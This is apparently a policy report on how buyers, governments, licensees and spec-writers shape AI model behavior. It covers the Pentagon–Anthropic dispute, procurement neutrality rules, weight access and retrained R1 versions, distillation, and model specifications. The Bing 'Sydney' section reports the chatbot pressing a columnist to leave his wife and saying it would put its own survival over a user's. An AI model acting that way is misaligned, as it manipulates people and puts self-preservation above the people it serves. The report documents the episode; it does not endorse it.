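On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges disagreed mostly about the word "manipulate." Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read it alongside "sabotage" and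 concluded that it required deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both readings.

The majority therefore accepted that a developer's ordinary influence over its own model can be a security risk. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, and it did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model already installed on a military network. Katsas had made the same point about new versions at the hearing in May, when he said that the AI of three months later would be "totally different" from the current one, as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

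The majority also worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations because their makers had constrained them too much. On free speech, it disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. It found that the reason was the company's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not its support for AI regulation.

The majority is right that testing one version of a model doesn't guarantee how the next will behave, and that a change in training could remove behavior the buyer relies on. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it, and they could keep the old one if the new one failed. Any replacement supplier would carry the same risk, since OpenAI and Google train new versions too. Unlike them, Anthropic had said openly which uses it would refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic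 would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that the ruling could turn a law against sabotage into a way to coerce contractors. Its members sell to the government and would benefit from a narrow reading, but the majority's definition does seem to cover any supplier that enforces an unwelcome limit in its contract.

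Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings in which smaller panels sided with the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts. Lin set aside the designation under the other, narrower law, and the panel majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of that law.

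### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified Pentagon systems within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes." It also said the models would not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people.

The published language of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon applied the weapons limit only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic had wanted a limit that applied even where the law allowed the use. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

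OpenAI relied more on safeguards. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei told his employees that the arrangement was "safety theater," though his company had just lost the work to OpenAI.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more technical power over the Pentagon's use of its model than Anthropic had. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, ran with a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A developer that runs its own filters in the cloud can block requests in real time. This difference would make it less likely that the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic was its technical influence over the model. The two companies differed more clearly over who would decide, under the contract,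 which lawful uses were acceptable.

Other developers accepted similar wording. xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Hegseth's deadline. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose." Google's contract reportedly included wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations. It also reportedly required Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asked. This term goes beyond permitting uses, because it lets the government change what the model will answer on government systems. No public record shows which settings, if any, Google has changed.

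### What the dispute changed in the models

The Pentagon's demand changed which models the Pentagon would use and what it could use them for, but it is not known to have changed how any developer trained a model. The two limits on Claude's use were in a contract, so Anthropic could have given them up without retraining any model.

Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, disagrees with this last point. He argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models willing to take part in lawful mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Constitution protects it from being forced to do so. He draws on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that Colorado could not compel a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples.

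Whether he is right depends on what Claude Gov does when someone asks for help with those tasks. A model trained to refuse them would still refuse after lawyers deleted the contract terms, and the Pentagon would then have needed a retrained version. Anthropic did train Claude Gov to follow human values, as it does its other models. But the court record describes the two limits as "purely contractual," and the Pentagon complained about Anthropic's terms rather than about refusals from Claude Gov. The public evidence therefore suggests that the dispute was about permission.

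Hegseth spoke of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions. That could mean deleting the contract terms or, if the model refused requests, making the company retrain it. He never used the act, so no court has decided whether it could require a developer to do either.

### Claude Gov and other government versions

Claude Gov is the clearest known case of a buyer's needs shaping a model. The Pentagon had access to it through Anthropic's partners from March 2025. Anthropic announced it that June and said it had built the models based on direct feedback from government customers. The models refused less often when working with classified material, understood intelligence and defense documents better, and were better with languages important to national security.

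An ordinary model might refuse to summarize a document marked secret because most people who paste one into a chatbot should not have it, but intelligence analysts handle such documents every day. An instruction in the system prompt might remove some of these refusals, but improving a model's knowledge of a dialect normally requires training. The change stayed in the version of Claude that national security customers used, and there is no sign that it altered the version everyone else uses.

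Anthropic would hardly have made Claude Gov without its government customers, so the evidence that they influenced the model is stronger than in most cases where a model changed after someone asked. But the description of Claude Gov's behavior comes mainly from Anthropic, and no outsider has published a comparison of its refusals with those of the commercial model.

Some AI products for government use the developer's existing models. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run its existing models inside their own Microsoft cloud accounts. This gave agencies more control over security and data but not a differently trained model. Later that year, OpenAI said it would also offer custom models for national security on a limited basis.

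For Claude Gov, Anthropic was willing to loosen its usage policy and train a model to refuse less, but it still prohibited two uses the government wanted. A buyer can therefore greatly influence a model's training and still be denied a particular permission.

### The order on ideological neutrality

The Pentagon dispute concerned what buyers could do with a model. In July 2025 the Trump administration had used purchasing to address what models say. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy:

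- Models should be truthful, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Models should be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers should not intentionally build ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma." It directed agencies to write the principles into contracts. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had broken these terms and not fixed the problem, the vendor would have to pay for removing the model.

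The second principle could easily affect how a model is trained, but a developer can satisfy much of it by disclosing documents. The order allows vendors to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, and it discourages agencies from demanding model weights. A developer with a slanted model could in principle comply by publishing the instruction that causes the slant.

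In December 2025 the White House budget office, which issues purchasing rules to agencies, explained how to apply the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must obtain at least a model's usage policy, its technical summary, a guide for users and a way to report bad answers. For some purchases they may also ask how the developer trained the model, what its system prompt contains and how it scored on tests for bias. Most of these requirements give the buyer information about the model but let the developer decide what goes into it.

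In March 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that would go further. It combined the neutrality principles with a license for "any lawful" government purpose. It would also bar AI systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A developer that sold its general model under such a clause would have to train away some refusals, switch off filters or supply a separate version. The agency published the proposal days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic. No developer is publicly known to have retrained a model to comply with the clause.

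### Did the neutrality rules change training?

Developers did work on political bias in 2025, but much of that work began before the order.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | OpenAI adds guidance to its Model Spec on objectivity and on not steering users toward an agenda |
| April 2025 | Meta says that its Llama 4 models refuse fewer questions on debated political topics and answer more evenly |
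| July 2025 | The executive order |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes a test of political bias and reports about 30 percent less of it in GPT-5 than in earlier models |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes a test that compares Claude's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides |
| December 2025 | The budget office's guidance |

GPT-5 came out fifteen days after the order, so OpenAI had probably finished most of the model's training before the order was issued. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. In Anthropic's test, Claude might have to argue for a Democratic policy and then for a Republican one, and the score depended on whether it was equally thorough and willing in both cases.

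The published tests are a more plausible response to the order. Both appeared within four months of it, and an agency could ask for results of this kind under the December guidance. But the companies had other reasons to publish them, since users on the right had long complained that chatbots leaned left, and a good score is useful in advertising. Political pressure before July may also have influenced the earlier changes, since conservatives had been criticizing "woke" AI well before the order. That would be evidence of the administration's general leverage rather than of the effect of purchasing terms, because none were yet in place.

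There would be much better evidence that the neutrality terms affect training if a developer's specification cited the order, or if a developer improved a test result after an agency rejected its model. No case of either is publicly known. Agencies also haven't shown that a model's answers matter much when they choose which models to buy. On July 14, 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In September, after the order, the General Services Administration made Grok available to agencies for 42 cents each. The neutrality terms therefore give agencies only a nominal right over training, though they may have encouraged developers to publish more about it.

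### Power to reward and power to punish

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic made this estimate while asking a court for help, so it had a reason to estimate high. But the penalties clearly worried buyers who had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

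The prospect of government business was a smaller incentive than the ultimatum, but it changed more. It led Anthropic to train Claude Gov, and in negotiations the company offered to drop most of its remaining restrictions on use. After the ultimatum, Anthropic kept the last two, partly because the Pentagon had already obtained the changes the company was willing to make. Anthropic had also publicly described the two limits as matters of conscience, so giving them up on a deadline would have damaged its reputation with staff and customers.

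The threat had other weaknesses. Lin concluded from the government's later filings that accepting the terms would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the penalties, and a seller has less reason to give in if doing so won't end the danger. The government also wanted the product. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use the model.

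Rewards also have limited influence. A government can pay for a version that speaks more languages without other customers noticing, but a change to the general model has to be worth more to the developer than the customers it might lose. A government can also punish developers it has never bought from, and punishment can discourage developers from setting limits in the first place. Private buyers mostly lack that power. A bank that dislikes Claude's refusals can move its business to OpenAI, but it has no authority to declare to its suppliers that Anthropic is a threat to national security.

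Anthropic's punishment may have persuaded other developers to accept the Pentagon's terms, but the timing makes this hard to show. xAI had reportedly agreed before the deadline, and OpenAI must have done at least some of its negotiating before the penalties were announced. Google reportedly agreed two months later, so the penalties are more likely to have influenced its decision. But Google had already removed a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's threats.

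## Access to the model's weights

A company with its own copy of a model's weights can retrain the model, for example to make it refuse less, whereas a buyer without the weights usually has to persuade the developer to do so. The company is limited only by the contract or license that came with the copy. Weight access therefore looks like the strongest control right over a model.

### Four kinds of access

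Most customers use a model through a chat window or an API. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. A customer can write a system prompt and supply documents, but the developer can replace the model, tighten its filters or close the account.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples the customer provides. This happens on the developer's servers and produces a private version of the model for that customer. A retailer might use it to teach a model its product names and a friendlier tone. Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, even on harmless examples, could accidentally weaken its refusals.

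A licensee can run its own copy of the weights on computers it controls. It can retrain the copy and choose its own filters, as far as the contract allows. If the licensee breaches the contract, the developer can end the license or sue, but it cannot directly restore the copy's old behavior. Anthropic has to tell its trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to anyone.

Open weights are those a developer publishes for anyone to download, and a downloaded copy lacks the safeguards around the developer's own service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,030 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13, while the same model was much more restricted on Alibaba's website.

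| Kind of access | What the holder can change | Whether the developer can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use through an interface | Instructions and supplied documents | Yes, at any time |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The behavior of a private version, within the developer's limits | Yes, by deleting that version |
| Licensed copy | The copy's training, instructions and filters, within the contract | Only by ending the license or going to court |
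| Open weights | Anything about the copy, within a license that is often very loose | No, though the developer can keep its next model private |

None of these changes affects the developer's original model. Even if a licensee retrains all the weights in its copy, every other copy stays the same.

In November 2026 Microsoft announced an offer that falls between fine-tuning and a licensed copy. Companies can license the weights of Microsoft's own MAI models but may run them only in Azure, its cloud (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). Customers adapt a model and run it in their own Azure accounts, while the weights remain unpublished (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*). A customer has more freedom than with ordinary fine-tuning but cannot move the adapted model to another cloud if it has a dispute with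 Microsoft.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a contractual license to use OpenAI's technology. It also owns shares in OpenAI, and Britain's competition authority found that it had material influence over the company. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the license when the two companies signed a new agreement that October.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032, even if OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it has defined roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. The agreement requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for models after that point, but the companies did not publicly define the phrase.

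Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research (its confidential methods for developing models) were to end in 2030 or when a panel of independent experts confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The same limit applies to models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. For other models, the weights, the architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning do not count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them for longer. The published terms do not specify how far it may use them to change a model's behavior.

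The expert panel replaced an arrangement in which OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. That had given OpenAI leverage, because a declaration might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The license also restricted OpenAI. The October agreement allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, which implies that the earlier contract had limited such releases. OpenAI had nonetheless published two open models that August, presumably with Microsoft's consent. Microsoft may therefore have had some control over whether OpenAI published weights, but it is not known to have blocked a release.

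In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost exclusivity, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to others (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products still normally appear first on Azure. The share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft no longer depends on technological progress, which removes another reason to argue about AGI. The companies did not say whether the earlier limit on research methods still applied.

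### GPT-4 in Bing

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft used its access to OpenAI's models to launch a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 itself five weeks later. Microsoft had connected the model to its search index and written the chatbot's instructions, which gave it the internal name Sydney.

The chatbot soon behaved strangely, especially in long conversations. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told a student in Munich who had published its instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each and users to fifty questions a day. These limits ended most of the strange exchanges without retraining.

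The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing before further training had reduced the inaccurate and bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead with the release. OpenAI brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work, and no comparable episode followed.

This is good evidence that Microsoft's access affected a deployment decision. OpenAI had advised against that decision, and the public got the model earlier and in a different form than OpenAI chose for its own product. It is harder to say why Bing's chatbot behaved as it did, because it differed from OpenAI's product in its instructions and use of search results, and probably also in the version of the model.

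Microsoft had tried the model on the public even earlier. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that reviewed the two companies' major releases. Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in the test, then acknowledged it after the article appeared. A November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney fits this account.

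According to the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the India test when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Kokotajlo said that the safety board did nothing to prevent the wider launch after it learned of the test.

The safety board's approval was formally required, but Microsoft could run the model without it, and no penalty for doing so is publicly known. When a company already has a working copy, an approval requirement restrains it only if it chooses to wait or expects a penalty for going ahead.

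### Two retrained versions of R1

The clearest cases of outsiders changing a model's training began with R1, a reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek published in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone modify it. Even when run on a user's own computer, R1 avoided many subjects that the Chinese government censors. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that comparable American models answered properly but R1 did not. Outright refusals made up less than 3 percent of its responses. The rest were stock answers, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been part of China.

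Perplexity, an American search company, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776 in February 2025. The company aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability, according to its *R1 1776*. Perplexity wanted the model for its own service and wrote that it could not use R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship," according to eWeek.

Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub made generally available in April (GitHub, 2025). *MAI-DS-R1* describes two aims: to get the model to answer questions on the blocked subjects and to make it less likely to help with harmful requests. The second aim mattered because R1 was already comparatively easy to misuse, and training a model to refuse less can easily make that worse.

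Both versions removed nearly all the refusals in the companies' own tests. Perplexity used more than 1,000 examples in several languages and reported that its model reasoned as well as before. Microsoft used about 3,300 questions in 11 languages, and its model answered 99.3 percent of them, the same share as R1 1776. Microsoft also reported that its model gave more relevant answers and produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Contrary to Perplexity's account, Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become noticeably worse at a set of math problems in Chinese. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a rival's, so tests by outsiders carry more weight.

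Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 no longer avoided the questions; it answered all 10,030 of them. To compare accuracy, they found a way to make the original R1 answer too, then asked two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate for 600 of the questions. The judges preferred the original R1 in 58 and 62.5 percent of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges make mistakes, but the result suggests that training a model to speak freely about a subject does not teach it the facts and may make it more likely to invent them.

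A second outside test found a problem in Perplexity's live service. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared a smaller R1 1776 model with and without compression. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics, most of them politically sensitive in China, while the uncompressed model refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model during development but was serving customers a compressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues, who also used Perplexity's service, probably ran their test after the fix.

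DeepSeek clearly would not have made either change itself. It had trained R1 to avoid these subjects and showed no sign of reconsidering. Within three months, Perplexity and Microsoft had retrained their copies to give different answers, without having to negotiate with or threaten DeepSeek.

### What a copy leaves unchanged

Neither company changed any of DeepSeek's decisions. DeepSeek's own chatbot and every unmodified copy of R1 kept refusing. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, and a developer who tests chatbots for political censorship found that it criticized the Chinese government less readily than any other DeepSeek model. Getting answers like Perplexity's from the new version would have required retraining it too.

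Retraining a large model also takes money and skill. R1 consists of 671 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they fill

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,342 gigabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 17 of them. Retraining needs several times as much memory because the computer must also track how to adjust each number. Naseh and colleagues considered this beyond what university researchers can normally afford. If each number is stored in one byte, nine chips can hold the model, which explains why companies compress their models despite surprises like Perplexity's.

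A modified copy also becomes outdated quickly. Companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, stopped offering Microsoft's version of R1 on December 12, 2025, about eight months after its release, and none had resumed by January 2026 (OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*). To keep control, a holder needs either a right to each new version or the ability to make its own.

Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, and in October 2025 it also obtained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, the resulting models must stay within a limit on computing power that is well above what today's leading models need. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* presents a reasoning model that Microsoft says it built from scratch. In July 2026 Microsoft was moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, as Stan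 (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Cost was probably one reason, but Microsoft would have less need to train its own model if it could get everything it wanted by adapting OpenAI's weights.

Access to a model's weights gives the holder more control over a particular copy than any other right does, but less influence over the developer than most. Perplexity has a copy of R1, for example, but DeepSeek can ignore its opinion of the model. A large customer without a copy may have more influence on the next version, because the developer wants to keep that customer's business.

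Weight access can still give its holder leverage by making the holder less dependent on the developer. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Satya Nadella said publicly that Microsoft had the rights and ability to continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared, which made his offer to hire OpenAI's staff more credible.

### Apple's versions of Gemini

Apple also has a right to adapt another developer's model, but the terms of its deal are less public than Microsoft's. In January 2026, Apple and Google said in a joint statement that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini under a multiyear deal (Google, 2026). Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that Apple had earlier planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

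The best account of Apple's access comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the deal, cited in The Information's March 2026 article *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model*. The person said Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centers. Apple could fine-tune a version to respond the way it wanted, and could use Gemini to produce smaller models for particular tasks or for its devices. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* reports that the Financial Times described the deal as a cloud computing contract, not a license. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a cloud contract can include the right to run and adapt a model, but they leave unclear whether Apple could keep using Gemini's weights after the contract ends.

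In June 2026 Apple introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google," without naming Gemini. All five started from a common foundation. Apple described extensive post-training, its own list of sensitive content, and safety training for different languages and cultures. Two of the models run on Apple's devices and three on servers. The most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and the other four run on Apple's chips.

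Apple therefore shapes how its own models behave. Siri might refuse a request that Gemini would answer, or the reverse, without Google changing anything. There is no public sign that Google has altered its general Gemini models to suit Apple, and no public contract shows whether Google can object to how Apple trains its versions.

### Copying abilities through answers

Apple can make smaller models from Gemini by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student's developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains the student to produce similar answers.

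Distillation works better with access to the weights, but it does not require it. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each time it calculates a probability for every word that could come next. After "This medicine may cause," the teacher might give "drowsiness" 60 percent, "nausea" 30 percent and "headaches" 10 percent. Someone who runs the teacher can read all these numbers and train the student to make

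−Σ p(w) log q(w)

as small as possible, where p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Through an ordinary interface, a customer usually sees only the word the teacher chose, perhaps "nausea." The student then learns as if that word had a probability of 100 percent. The lesson is cruder, but a customer can make up for this by collecting many more answers.

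A student model can acquire its teacher's behaviors along with its abilities. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's avoidance of sensitive subjects could pass to a student, though imperfectly. But the student's developer chooses the questions and can edit or replace the teacher's answers, so the developer can copy a model's programming skill and still train in its own refusals.

A company with no license, shares or board seat can still obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, by buying access like any other customer and training its own model on the outputs. DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, but these restrictions are hard to enforce against customers that hide their identity or operate abroad.

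In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Apple is paying to distill Gemini, a practice these companies allegedly carry out in secret on American models, according to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*.

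The two governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong and how much it matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible as a general explanation, because DeepSeek and others have also published original work on training models cheaply. But only the companies know how much of their training data came from American models.

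American developers can make further copying harder by looking for suspicious accounts, blocking them and hiding a model's detailed reasoning. These measures don't affect the answers a competitor has already collected or the model it has trained on them.

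## Approval of the document that says how a model should behave

Someone without a copy of a model's weights might still hope to control its model specification, the text its developer trains it to follow. A specification covers far more behavior than any purchasing contract, so the right to approve one looks very powerful. Developers in several countries now publish these documents, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. No outsider is known to have a vote on OpenAI's or Anthropic's specification. In China, a regulator must approve a chatbot before the public can use it, and examines both the chatbot's answers and the company's documents.

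### How the text enters training

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read, including its own staff. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation," meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants without specifying how to produce it. The current version, announced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Each rule has a level of authority, with the strictest rules at root level. A user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and even a hint can override a guideline.

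One way OpenAI teaches such rules is *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of that name. It has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a request together with the relevant part of a specification. The model reasons about the text and then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the text, scores the answers, and the researchers keep the best ones.
3. They train the first model on these examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rule without seeing it.
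4. In further training, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rule.

OpenAI uses other techniques for behaviors such as tone and expressing uncertainty, so a party that approved the Spec would not have approved all of the training.

Anthropic wrote its constitution with Claude as the main reader. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed its use in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where training rewards better answers. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the text to rank responses. Suppose Claude drafts two answers to a request for a tobacco business plan, one with the plan and one with a lecture. A model applying the constitution might rank the plan higher, and training would then make similar answers more likely.

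The wording of the document also affects testing. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. Anyone who can change a sentence in the Spec can therefore change what counts as a failure, even before the model changes.

### Who may change the text

Staff from across OpenAI approve changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI names no customer, investor or regulator among the approvers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes how the company divides roles: OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

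OpenAI made substantial changes to its Model Spec in October without needing anyone else's consent, and it is free to ignore outside criticism of them. It moved the rule on controlling and reporting an action's side effects from root level to user level, so users can now override it. It also removed sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted both changes, though he reported Claude's assessment that the first made no functional difference.

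Anthropic also keeps the decision inside the company. Under the constitution, Anthropic's "official processes for legitimate decision-making" determine what the company decides about Claude, and Askell and colleagues name government regulation as a legitimate outside influence. They also want Claude to withhold its support if a group inside Anthropic tries to bypass these processes to decide how Claude is trained. They thank external reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors, but they give neither group a vote, and no public document gives one to Anthropic's trust.

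In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of amendments. But he thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is an early draft on very difficult questions and circumstances will change quickly. This is a good reason to let Anthropic correct mistakes without delay. However, if the document is easy to amend, an outsider who wins a favorable sentence has no assurance that it will last.

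Consultation, comment and approval can look similar from outside. Suppose a developer drafts a rule on drug doses and a medical association dislikes it. If the developer consults the association, it asks for an opinion before deciding but may disregard it. If the association only comments, it publishes an objection that nobody at the developer has to read. If the association has a right of approval, the rule cannot take effect without its agreement.

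A Lawfare article raised the question of whether people who examine Claude's constitution would ever get meaningful authority to amend it. Anthropic has announced no such authority so far. The US neutrality rules for purchased AI also give outsiders no right of approval, since they let a vendor disclose its specification without giving the buyer a vote on it.

### Asking the public

Both companies have asked large groups of people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of US adults, to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform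 for large group discussions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution," about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

Anthropic then trained two small models by the same method, one on the public text and the other on the company's. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported that the model trained on the public text showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, while the two did equally well in language and math. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The two models differed mainly in the text they were trained on, so these results are good evidence that changing the text can change behavior.

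In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to adopt and did not give the participants control of its commercial models.

OpenAI says it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. That August, it described a fuller process in *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

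Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree and ranked four possible answers to each prompt, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

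The 80 percent figure is a weak measure of public support for the Spec. The ranking model had trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's preferences for reasons unrelated to the text. A different model might also have applied the same rules differently.

OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and proposed new wording, and a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, wrote proposals and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, such as how much participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, describes one adopted change as a clarification of the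 rules on political content.

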